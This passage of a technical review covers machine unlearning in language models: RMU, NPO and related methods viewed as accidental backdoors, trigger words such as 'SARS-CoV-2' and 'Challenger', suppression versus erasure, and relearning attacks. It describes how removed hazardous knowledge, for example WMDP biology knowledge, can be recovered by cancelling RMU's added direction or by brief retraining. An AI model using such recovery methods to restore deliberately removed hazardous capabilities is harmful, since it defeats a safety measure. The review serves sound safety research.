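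Preference methods such as NPO have no target vector, so the comparison needs another step. Huu-Tien and colleagues add a small random vector $\mathbf{v}$, with variance $\mu$ in every direction, to the representation of a forget-set text. To second order, the average loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}[\ell(\mathbf{z}^f + \mathbf{v})] \approx \ell(\mathbf{z}^f) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 \ell(\mathbf{z}^f)\right)$$

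The trace adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. If the loss curves upwards, noise raises it on average, and NPO also raises the loss on forget-set answers. The researchers conclude that NPO in effect adds noise to the model's representations of those texts.

The derivation shows only the converse, that noise raises the loss, and many other changes would raise it too. It also requires upward curvature, which the researchers concede is hard to guarantee in a deep network. As more direct evidence, they measured how strongly one layer's behaviour changes when its input becomes noisy. Both RMU-type and preference methods reduced this sensitivity, as they had predicted. Even so, the backdoor account describes NPO's training only loosely, although it describes RMU's quite literally.

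The analogy has limits for RMU as well. Huu-Tien and colleagues stress that the model gains no new malicious ability. An attacker usually optimises a trigger to work reliably and would avoid words that ordinary users type, whereas unlearning creates triggers by accident, so they work less reliably and appear in ordinary questions. Their effect is also less specific than an attacker would want, since a forget-token may produce a fluent wrong answer or nonsense. The developer intends the disruption when the question is hazardous, so it is a side effect only when the same word disrupts a harmless question.

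The researchers also argue that unlearning hides the target knowledge behind the trigger instead of erasing it. As part of their evidence, they tried to recover the knowledge by removing the direction that unlearning had introduced into an RMU model's activations. The model's WMDP biology score rose from 28.0 to as much as 64.0 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for the original model.

### The noise theorem

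Suppose someone adds a forget-token to a harmless question, and let $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ be the resulting change in the unlearned model's representation at one layer. Huu-Tien and colleagues assume that $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is small and behaves like Gaussian noise, meaning that it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\eta$ in every direction. Their Theorem 1 states that the change in the model's output, $\Delta$, then follows a normal distribution too:

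$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\; \eta\, \mathbf{J}^\top \mathbf{J})$$

$\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each part of the output responds to a small change in each component of the representation. The forget-token scatters the output around its proper value without favouring any particular answer. The scatter grows with the size of the disturbance and with the model's sensitivity on that question.

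For example, suppose the correct answer scores 1 higher than the only plausible alternative. If the noise in this gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, the alternative scores higher about 2 per cent of the time. This rises to 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 1, and to 31 per cent with 2. Each doubling of the standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in $\eta$.

The theorem assumes that forget-tokens add normal noise to the representation. Its result follows almost immediately, because a linear approximation turns that noise into normal noise in the output. The theorem's relevance therefore depends on whether forget-tokens really behave like noise, an assumption that does not fit well with the backdoor account. RMU pushes forget-tokens towards one fixed vector, so they should probably shift a question's representation in a consistent direction, which noise with mean zero would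 not do.

To check the assumption, the researchers measured the shifts at layer 7 and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The plots looked roughly normal and centred near zero, but they covered only two of the thousands of directions in a representation in a model of this size. The usual method for finding these two directions, principal component analysis, also subtracts the average shift before plotting, which would hide the consistent shift that the backdoor account predicts.

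The theorem's practical prediction that a larger disturbance causes more errors is plausible on either account. In RMU, the steering coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Huu-Tien and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7 with a range of $c$ values and found that accuracy on questions containing a forget-token tended to fall as $c$ rose. They saw the same trend in Adaptive RMU, a variant that makes the target's length a multiple of the original representation's length.

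Developers would not notice this drawback if they chose $c$ by its effect on the standard WMDP and MMLU scores, as earlier work did. That work also found that unlearning at a deeper layer requires a larger $c$, so the researchers suggest unlearning at an earlier layer.

### A wrong option that should make no difference

Huu-Tien and colleagues tested for triggers by altering MMLU questions. In each question they replaced one wrong option, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set, and left the correct option alone. They took the idea from Thaker and colleagues, who had used it in a critique of unlearning benchmarks. One altered question asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve, and offers the name of a virus alongside three descriptions of paralysis. (The sample prompt in the paper's appendix prints the name as "SARS-CoV-19", so the exact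 string is slightly uncertain.)

The change should make the question easier, if anything, because one option is now obviously wrong. The original Zephyr-7B model improved slightly, from 58.4 to 59.8 per cent, but the unlearned models did worse, as the table shows.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU (%) | MMLU with the virus name (%) | With the virus name, after noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
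| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO + KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

RSV (random steering vector) adds a random vector to the original representation of a forget-set text instead of replacing it. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a refusal such as "I don't know" over the forget-set answer. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the frozen copy in its forget term. KL and MSE both measure how far the model's predictions on the retain set have drifted from the original model's.

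The paper summarises the damage as a reduction rate, which is the percentage of the original model's accuracy that an unlearned model has lost. It averaged 23.3 per cent for the RMU family and 43.3 per cent for the preference methods. These are relative losses. In percentage points of accuracy, the table gives average drops of about 13 and 26. (It also gives a relative loss closer to 22 per cent for the RMU family, a small discrepancy within the paper.)

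The models still scored between 53 and 57 per cent on the ordinary questions, so they had not lost the knowledge. When the virus name was present, they failed and the original model did not, which identifies a spurious association. DPO with the MSE retain term fell to chance accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show whether the models chose the virus name or another wrong option.

In Zephyr, the RMU family is more robust on average than the preference methods. Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that it is consistently more robust, but their results for other models are mixed. In Mistral-7B, the virus name cut RMU's accuracy from 58.2 to 27.2 per cent, a larger drop than for NPO with the KL retain term, which fell from 56.5 to 31.4 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, RMU's accuracy dropped almost as much as NPO's, from 60.3 to 34.4 per cent compared with 53.8 to 26.2 per cent.

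Some words do much more harm than others. The researchers ranked two-word phrases from the forget-set documents by how close in meaning each was to its document, and found that closer phrases lowered accuracy more. For RMU in Zephyr, longer phrases of this kind reduced accuracy further, from 52.7 per cent with two words to 48.3 with four, 44.6 with eight and 41.8 with sixteen. The trigger therefore depends partly on topic and not just on single words.

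Everyday words have some protection because they also occur in the retain set. But Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* that badly chosen or malicious deletion requests can still attach the same failure to them, so that ordinary users trigger it by accident. To counter this, they add a term to the unlearning objective that encourages the model to forget only within the intended scope.

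### Adding noise to the retain set

If the forget term acts like a backdoor attack, the retain term can act as the defence. Huu-Tien and colleagues propose random noise augmentation, which blurs the frozen copy's representation at one layer before the retain term compares the model with it:

$$\mathbf{z}^r_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \mathbf{z}^r_{\text{ref}} + \boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \nu \mathbf{I})$$

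Methods in the RMU family use the blurred representation as the target, while preference methods pass it through the frozen copy's remaining layers and use the resulting predictions. The researchers expect a model trained on blurred targets to react less sharply when a forget-token disturbs its representations.

They report the benefit as a recovery rate, the share of lost accuracy that the noise restores. It averaged 66.3 per cent for the RMU family and 51.7 per cent for the preference methods, but individual methods varied widely. Plain RMU recovered 34.2 per cent, NPO with MSE only 18.5 per cent, and DPO with MSE 91.4 per cent.

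A second theorem estimates the probability that a noise-trained model resists the disturbance, in the sense that the forget-token does not raise its loss:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1 + \rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the loss's sensitivity to changes in the representation when the forget-token is present, divided by its sensitivity when the token is absent. If the two sensitivities are equal and the training noise has the same variance as the disturbance, $P$ is about 35 per cent. Four times as much noise raises it to 42 per cent. The paper describes this resistance as holding "with high probability", but under its formula $P$ cannot exceed 50 per cent, however much noise is added.

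The formula predicts that the benefit will level off as the noise grows. In the experiments, accuracy on the altered questions first rose with $\nu$ and then fell. The formula doesn't account for the fall because it has no term for the harm that heavy noise does to ordinary knowledge.

The theorem doesn't really explain why adding noise often helps in the experiments. It treats the finished model's representations as noisy, but the noise exists only during training. RMU's retain term is also a squared distance, so adding zero-mean noise to its target raises the average loss by a constant without moving the minimum. For the RMU family, the benefit therefore probably comes from how noise alters the path of a short training run, which was 500 steps in these experiments.

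The method did little harm to performance on other tasks. Huu-Tien and colleagues ran eight further tests of truthfulness, toxicity, common sense, reading and science. Most scores changed by less than two percentage points, and the largest drop was 2.6 points, on a truthfulness test after NPO with KL. The method does require a search for a suitable noise level, which would take a lot of computation for a very large model.

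Noise also weakened the removal somewhat. The average WMDP score rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points in Zephyr, and from 27.9 to 33.2 per cent after NPO in Llama-3-8B. When the researchers retrained the models on a few forget-set samples, those trained with noise regained the removed knowledge faster.

Adding noise works poorly when the underlying unlearning is too strong. On MUSE's news articles, RMU with $c = 150$ reduced the score for knowledge of the removed articles from 64.2 to 13.7, but it also reduced the score for articles the model should have kept from 64.2 to 18.0. The heaviest noise tested raised the scores back to 53.9 for the removed articles and 51.0 for the others, so it mostly undid the unlearning.

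The defence also did not work against every trigger. Noise did not help plain RMU on phrases closest in meaning to the forget-set documents, regardless of phrase length and even at the best noise level. With two-word phrases, plain RMU's accuracy was 52.7 per cent without noise and 52.1 per cent with it.

A robustness score therefore needs to be read alongside a forgetting score. For example, dropout, a standard training technique that randomly sets some values inside the network to zero, raised the accuracy of NPO with MSE on the altered questions to 58.7 per cent, almost the original level. But the model had no trigger because it had hardly unlearned anything. Its WMDP score was 51.9, compared with 54.4 before unlearning.

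In the noise experiments, Llama-3-8B scored 34.7 per cent on MMLU's college biology questions after RMU, and 60.4 per cent after RMU with noise training. These questions contain no planted word, but they naturally share vocabulary with the WMDP forget set, so some of the apparent loss of biology knowledge may be a reaction to that vocabulary. Weaker unlearning could also explain part of the improvement, but the WMDP score rose by only 3.2 points.

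### Harmless uses of "Challenger"

Changing an answer option is an artificial way to introduce a trigger. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions in which a word from the forget set has another meaning. They had Llama-3.2-3B unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart soon after launch. The forget set contained 25 questions that mention Challenger and rewordings of each. The retain set covered related subjects, such as other space missions, but never used the word "Challenger".

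The researchers then asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including which ship the ocean trench Challenger Deep is named after, which carmaker produces the Challenger, and which letter of the word repeats first. They wanted the unlearned model to answer much as the original had, even where the original was wrong. They also asked every question with "challenger" in lower case.

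RMU produced gibberish for all ten questions with the capital letter. Asked for the antonym of "Challenger" in a title competition, it repeated fragments such as "in what?". Given "challenger" with a small "c", it replied "Adversary", which is wrong but sensible. Language models typically convert the two spellings into different tokens, and Peleg and colleagues conclude that RMU had learned to filter the capitalised form rather than the meaning.

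JensUn trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". The trained model inserted "No" into its replies to six of the ten capitalised questions and two of the ten lower-case ones. Sometimes it just repeated the word. At other times the added "No" made a fluent but false sentence, such as "No letter appears twice in the word." With only ten questions, this difference could be chance, but the difference for RMU is too large for that.

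Lower-case spelling can also affect the original model. That model correctly named HMS Challenger as the ship "Challenger Deep" is named after, but answered "Trieste" when the question had "challenger Deep". A fair test therefore compares each answer from an unlearned model with the original model's answer to the same question, spelled the same way.

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, gave mostly repetitive or incoherent answers with either spelling, so its output had degraded more generally. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but in two cases it brought up the shuttle disaster unprompted. It also gave some fluent but wrong answers, such as attributing Challenger Deep's name to two other ships. Of the six methods, only PDU and JensUn++ answered every question without gibberish or a refusal.

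### Why two methods avoided the trigger

PDU and JensUn++ have little in common. PDU suppresses the forget-set answers without specifying what the model should output instead. It treats the task as a constrained optimisation problem and solves it with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight of the constraints during training.

JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed from JensUn, trains the model to give a complete refusal. Both versions use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

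$$\text{JS}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure that can grow without limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, so the forget term doesn't reward ever greater changes as gradient ascent does. On forget-set questions, the training moves the model's predictions towards the refusal. On retain-set questions, it keeps them close to the original model's predictions.

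JensUn++ makes several changes to this scheme. Its refusal imitates what the original model says when someone asks about invented facts, with "Unfortunately," added in front. During training, the model sometimes has to begin the refusal after part of the correct answer is already in place, so that it learns to stop midway. The method also rescales the forget term at each step by

$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}$$

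where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the retain and forget terms with respect to the output scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This stops the forget term from dominating early in training, when the model still matches the original on the retain set and $g_r$ is therefore small. Finally, the method pairs retain-set questions with forget-set questions of the same form. A question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a race, for example, can accompany one about how many seconds Challenger flew.

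Peleg and colleagues did not test which of these changes prevents the trigger. The choice of refusal may matter, since replies often begin with "No" and much more rarely with "Unfortunately,". Preserving the original model's behaviour on the retain set can't be enough, because RMU does that too and failed on every capitalised question.

As with dropout, PDU may have left no trigger partly because its unlearning was weak. After PDU, the model could still give 92 per cent of the facts about the disaster in response to at least one of several kinds of question, compared with 4 per cent after JensUn++.

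However, a model that has unlearned little can still fail on trigger words. RMU's model retained all of the facts by the same count, yet it was the model that failed on every capitalised question. It revealed only 4 per cent of the facts when asked about Challenger by name. The figure rose to 80 per cent once the researchers included indirect references to the event, such as the disaster of January 1986. It was 100 per cent when they gave the fact and asked which shuttle it concerned.

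This is strong evidence for the backdoor account of RMU. The model failed on harmless questions when the name was present, and it produced the supposedly removed facts when the name was absent. RMU had made the model react to the name while leaving most of its knowledge of the disaster in place.

Unlike RMU, JensUn++ left the model able to distinguish the shuttle Challenger from the ocean trench, but the model still failed on questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster. Asked when the shuttle first flew, it replied that it could not verify the information. It answered none of the test questions about the shuttle's other history correctly, whereas the original model had answered 44 per cent correctly.

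Peleg and colleagues found that a broader retain set helped. It included questions about the shuttle itself, questions that used forget-set words in other ways, and questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set. With it, JensUn++ answered 36 per cent of the questions about the shuttle's other history. The researchers call the questions about other uses of the words essential, but when they removed only those questions, JensUn++'s accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind rose slightly, from 62 to 68 per cent. They suggest that the questions about the shuttle already supplied harmless examples of the word "Challenger".

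## What unlearning adds inside the network

RMU trained the Challenger model to react to the name but left most of the facts intact. Other unlearning methods seem to have a similar effect.

Unlearning can erase a fact or suppress it. An answer's score is roughly the sum of contributions from many parts of the network. As a simplified example, suppose two groups of neurons each add 3 to the score of "Paris" when a question asks where a certain person was born. Unlearning can erase the fact by shrinking both contributions to zero, or suppress it by leaving them in place and training a third group to subtract 6 whenever the person's name appears. "Paris" ends up with the same score either way, so the model's answer to the question can't show which happened.

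The third group is a new association between the name and a low score for the true answer. A model trained without data about the person would not be expected to rank Paris below other cities. The group may also respond to harmless questions that contain the name, as happens with forget-tokens. If later training disables the group, the fact comes back.

### True answers ranked too low

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) measured this negative link in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. The models learned the birthplaces of 108 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities, and then unlearned 48 of those birthplaces. For comparison, Kaleem trained other versions without those 48 birthplaces.

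In Qwen3, NPO pushed the log-probability of the true city 23 to 46 units below its level in the never-taught model. Some of this was general damage, because NPO also lowered the scores of cities assigned to people no model had learned about. Subtracting that damage leaves a gap of 13 to 32, and even 13 makes the true city's probability several hundred thousand times too low. For RMU, the remaining gap was about 7, or a factor of roughly 800.

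Kaleem also ran NPO with the lower layers frozen, which ensured that the facts survived in the resulting models. Their answers to the test questions were almost indistinguishable from those of the models that were never taught the facts, but tools that read the internal layers could tell the two groups apart.

### Neurons that push an answer down

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tried to locate the suppressing neurons. They treat each single number in a layer's representation as a neuron and score its influence on a fact:

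$$A_{i,k} = h_{i,k} \times \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

Here $h_{i,k}$ is the value of neuron $i$ at token $k$, and the derivative measures how the probability of the answer $y$ responds to a small change in that value. A neuron's score is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

For each neuron, the researchers took the highest and the lowest score over all tokens, before and after unlearning, and averaged the changes over the $n$ facts in the forget set:

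$$D_i^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{before}} - \max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{after}}\right), \qquad D_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\min_k A_{i,k}^{\text{before}} - \min_k A_{i,k}^{\text{after}}\right)$$

A large $D^+$ means the neuron supports the answers less than before unlearning, which indicates erasure. A large $D^-$ means it suppresses them more. Yang and colleagues call neurons with a large $D^-$ spurious unlearning neurons, and they set negative values of either measure to zero.

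They applied this to Llama-3.2 3B and FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities, with 5 per cent of the questions as the forget set. For most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. Under GradDiff, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine the earlier tokens that each token draws information from. The researchers therefore think the new neurons cut the connections that carry knowledge between tokens.

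However, the measure has a weakness. For a one-token answer, the derivative contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is 0.05 when the answer's probability $P$ is 0.95 and 0.22 when it is 0.33. If unlearning makes a confident model unsure, the score of an unchanged neuron can therefore become more than four times as large. $D^-$ includes this growth for negative scores, but $D^+$ excludes it for positive scores. Yang and colleagues found that positive scores also grew after GradDiff, which they interpret as competition between neurons, but some of that growth could come from the formula.

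In a separate check that avoids this problem, the researchers converted each layer's representation into a provisional prediction and compared the scores of the true answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. If a layer holds no information about the answer, the true one should score higher half the time. After GradDiff, it scored higher only about 20 per cent of the time in layers 18 to 27, so the negative link that Kaleem measured in the output was also present inside the network.

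### Penalising suppression during training

Yang and colleagues' own method, Ssiuu (short for "suppressing spurious unlearning neurons"), adds a penalty to GradDiff:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^-} \sum_{(x,y)} \left(A_i^{(t-1)} - A_i^{(t)}\right)^2$$

$A_i^{(t)}$ is a version of the influence score that takes less compute, obtained by multiplying each weight by its gradient at training step $t$. The set $\mathcal{I}^-$ contains the weights whose score is currently negative. A penalty on increasing their negative influence favors lowering the answer's probability by reducing positive influence instead. The penalty leaves the original negative influence in place because ordinary language ability may depend on it. However, it compares each step only with the one before and squares the difference, so a change spread evenly over ten steps incurs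 a tenth of the penalty for the same change made at once. Suppression could therefore still grow slowly.

With Ssiuu, Llama answered 84.7 per cent of questions outside the forget set correctly, compared with 81.0 per cent with GradDiff and 89.2 per cent for the original model. The layers' provisional predictions stayed near 50 per cent, as they should in a model without the knowledge.

To see whether the removed facts had survived, the researchers briefly trained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Accuracy reached 68.4 per cent after gradient ascent, 52.6 after RMU and 48.1 after GradDiff, but only 18.3 after NPO and 14.8 after Ssiuu.

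These questions had three options, so guessing would give 33 per cent. The test used only questions the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so a score below 33 per cent may just mean that it repeated its wrong answers. Scores above that are better evidence of surviving knowledge, although the whole forget set held only about 33 questions. When the extra training used unrelated material, no Llama model scored above 33.3 per cent, so those results don't show that any knowledge returned.

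On TOFU, the researchers scored answers by word overlap. The same test raised the score from 17.8 to 31.8 after unlearning with Ssiuu and from 19.3 to 45.4 after unlearning with GradDiff. Ssiuu seems to reduce suppression on TOFU without erasing everything.

### The signal that RMU adds

RMU's addition is easier to see because its loss specifies a target. In an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the internal activations of Zephyr before and after RMU on hazardous prompts. The activations differed little until layer 8, where RMU had aimed its training and where their direction changed sharply and their length jumped. Arditi and Chughtai describe RMU as adding a large random vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. When they cancelled this signal, as Huu-Tien and colleagues later did too, the model became coherent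 again and recovered much but not all of its lost accuracy.

The signal can also affect text unrelated to the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of RMU that adds a meaningful direction to the representations of hazardous texts. One such direction ran from negative to positive sentiment. Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent, about as far as with a random direction. But the share of negative film reviews that the model labelled as negative also fell, from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent, compared with a fall to 77.1 per cent with a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, so it is unlikely to push harmless answers towards a recognisable theme.

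### Comparing the network before and after

Several studies find that unlearning mainly changes the later part of the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that representations of the same input stayed almost the same in the first two-thirds of the layers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) summarises earlier work by Hong and colleagues, which found that unlearning changed how strongly some late neurons fired but not what they added to the representation when they fired. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. The final part of the model controls how much its output reveals, while the information in its representations depends on the earlier layers, so training can hide an answer without changing those layers.

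Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* whether internal changes of this kind predict how reversible the forgetting is. They removed research abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B. After one removal by gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate tested, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 65.4 per cent, but the main direction of variation in each layer's representations hardly changed.

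They next carried out 100 removals in a row at different learning rates, then briefly trained the model on all the removed texts. The last column of the table gives the average distance the layers' representations moved, measured along the two directions in which the original representations varied most.

| Model | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Internal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
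| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Low learning rate, after 100 removals | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Same model, after further training | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 |
| High learning rate, after 100 removals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133.2 |
| Same model, after further training | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 |

Judged by accuracy, both models were ruined. The internal distances differed more than tenfold, and only the model with the smaller distance recovered.

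Recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the further training taught the model the same texts again. Recovery on the retain set, where accuracy rose from 6.2 to 65.0 per cent, is stronger evidence because the further training did not include those texts. At the low learning rate, most of the damage to other knowledge was therefore suppression too, although it would have looked like lost knowledge on an ordinary test.

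### Evidence that knowledge is weakened

Unlearning sometimes changes the stored knowledge itself. Kaleem trained simple classifiers to predict the forgotten birthplaces from Qwen3's internal representations. The classifiers were right 11 to 17 per cent of the time after NPO and 10 per cent after RMU, about the same as for a model that had never learned the facts. NPO also lowered the true answer's score in the middle layers, not only in the last few. But both unlearned models relearned the facts faster than a never-taught model learned them. Kaleem suggests that the weights may have stayed close to their old values even though the classifiers could no longer predict the answer.

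Arditi and Chughtai suggest a possible reason why some accuracy did not return in their RMU model. RMU changes what certain neurons write but not what makes them fire. Neurons that used to supply knowledge in hazardous contexts may now write noise, and cancelling the noise would not restore that knowledge. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

Erasure can also be partial. Lee and colleagues measure it by copying internal states into the original model and recording how far the forgotten answer's probability falls. They do this with states from the unlearned model and with states from a model that was never taught the material. Dividing the first fall by the second gives a score from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for erasure. In a check on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a model that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.50. Lee and colleagues cap the score at 1, so a state that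 pushes the answer's probability below the level reached with the never-taught model's states also counts as fully erased.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of lasting removal. A model's representations vary mostly along a few main directions that many texts share. The researchers found that unlearning mainly moves representations along these directions, and that further training often reverses more than 90 per cent of this movement. Changes along the minor directions last longer. The researchers therefore removed the main directions from the unlearning loss so that training would act on the minor ones.

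They combined this loss with a filter that removes the main directions from the gradients as well, and applied both to a method that makes the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's layers unlike the originals. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6 to 25.9 per cent, and retraining on related material raised it only to 31.6. Without the new loss and the filter, retraining brought it back to 55.8. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 65.1 to 64.7 per cent. Much of the resistance to retraining came from the filter, which held the retrained score to 37.2 without the new loss. Adding only the new loss to RMU made almost no difference.

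Xu and colleagues also found a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. After 50 removals, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5. Retain-set accuracy also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent. Training on unrelated data is an easier test for unlearning to pass than the one in their main experiments, where training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

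### A separate inhibitor at each stage

If suppression is hard to avoid, a developer could try to make it less fragile. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Training on part of the set could disable that mechanism and restore the model's knowledge of the rest.

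The method splits the forget set into parts $F_1$ to $F_k$. At stage $i$, the model unlearns $F_1$ to $F_i$ while the retain set temporarily includes $F_{i+1}$ to $F_k$. With three parts A, B and C, the model first unlearns A while keeping B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. An inhibitor from the first stage has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so later training on C should leave that inhibitor intact.

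Qian and colleagues first tried layered unlearning with two parts, A and B, in a small classifier of points on a plane. Retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93 per cent after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30 per cent after layered unlearning. Retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96 per cent, so the protection worked in only one direction.

In a one-layer language model with three tokens, the protection worked in both directions. Moving the attention components from the layered model into the ordinary one transferred most of the protection. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that suppression forms largely in attention, although the toy model is far simpler than Llama.

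The one-way pattern appeared again when the researchers applied RMU to Zephyr with three parts of WMDP. Retraining on C brought accuracy on A to 43 per cent after ordinary RMU but only 26 per cent after the layered version, about the level of guessing. Retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 45 per cent after ordinary RMU and 50 per cent after the layered version, so layering left C, the last part, slightly less protected. Retraining on data in a different form also weakened the protection. The results are consistent with separate inhibitors, but the researchers inferred these from what retraining restored and did not isolate them inside Zephyr.

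### Suppression over many removals

An ordinary series of removals has less structure than Layered Unlearning. Its early stages can't deliberately preserve material that nobody has yet asked to remove. Once the earlier forget sets are gone, nothing in training keeps the old inhibitors working, so a later update could disable one and let removed knowledge return.

Each new removal could extend an existing inhibitor, making it respond to a wider range of text, including more harmless text, or create a new link with its own possible false triggers. The experiments don't establish which happens over a long series of removals, but either would let spurious associations accumulate while the underlying knowledge stayed largely intact. Inhibitors also become harder to keep separate as their number grows. Qian and colleagues point out that the model must distinguish every pair of parts, which means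 3 pairs for three parts but 4,950 for a hundred.

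## How damage spreads to harmless knowledge and to behaviour

Even a single removal can harm related knowledge. Li and colleagues saw sharp losses in virology and computer security after RMU in all three models they tested. The table compares those subjects with two that are less closely related to the removed material.

| MMLU accuracy, before → after (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
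| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's score on harmless virology questions fell to about the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It lost 97 per cent of its advantage over guessing on these questions, compared with 84 per cent on the hazardous WMDP biology questions that were the target. Yi also lost more on harmless virology than on the target, while Mixtral lost less. Zephyr's score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the researchers had not tried to lower, stayed at 45.8 per cent.

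The two large losses together lower the overall MMLU score by less than half a point because the affected subjects have few questions. Of about 14,000 questions, 166 are on virology and 100 are on computer security. Zephyr answered 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer computer security questions correctly.

Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr. Removing international and professional law cut the score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent. Removing economics cut the econometrics score only from 45.6 to 41.2 per cent, a difference of five questions. Removing physics cut the mathematics score from 34.6 to 29.2 per cent. Jurisprudence shares most of its concepts and vocabulary with the law questions, whereas econometrics is largely statistics, so the size of the loss seems to depend on how much the two subjects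 overlap.

### Damage at increasing distance

A handful of subject scores can't show how far the damage reaches. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, set out to measure it as a function of distance from the removed topic. If $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ the unlearned one and $U$ the accuracy on questions about a concept, they define the ripple effect at distance $x$ from a removed concept $c$ as

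$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\left[U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\right]$$

This is the average accuracy lost on concepts at distance $x$. Plotting it for every $x$ gives a curve, whereas a conventional test gives one score for the forget set and another for everything else.

To build the questions, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the main topic of each of 1,273 WMDP biology questions, which gave 584 distinct topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar numerical representations. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, producing a set of 352,961 questions.

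For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles cover other kinds of influenza. Rhinoviruses rank between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Articles beyond that are unrelated, such as one on database software. Some close matches share only a word with the subject, such as the articles on a music album and the blood orange that are among the nearest to Agent Orange, the herbicide.

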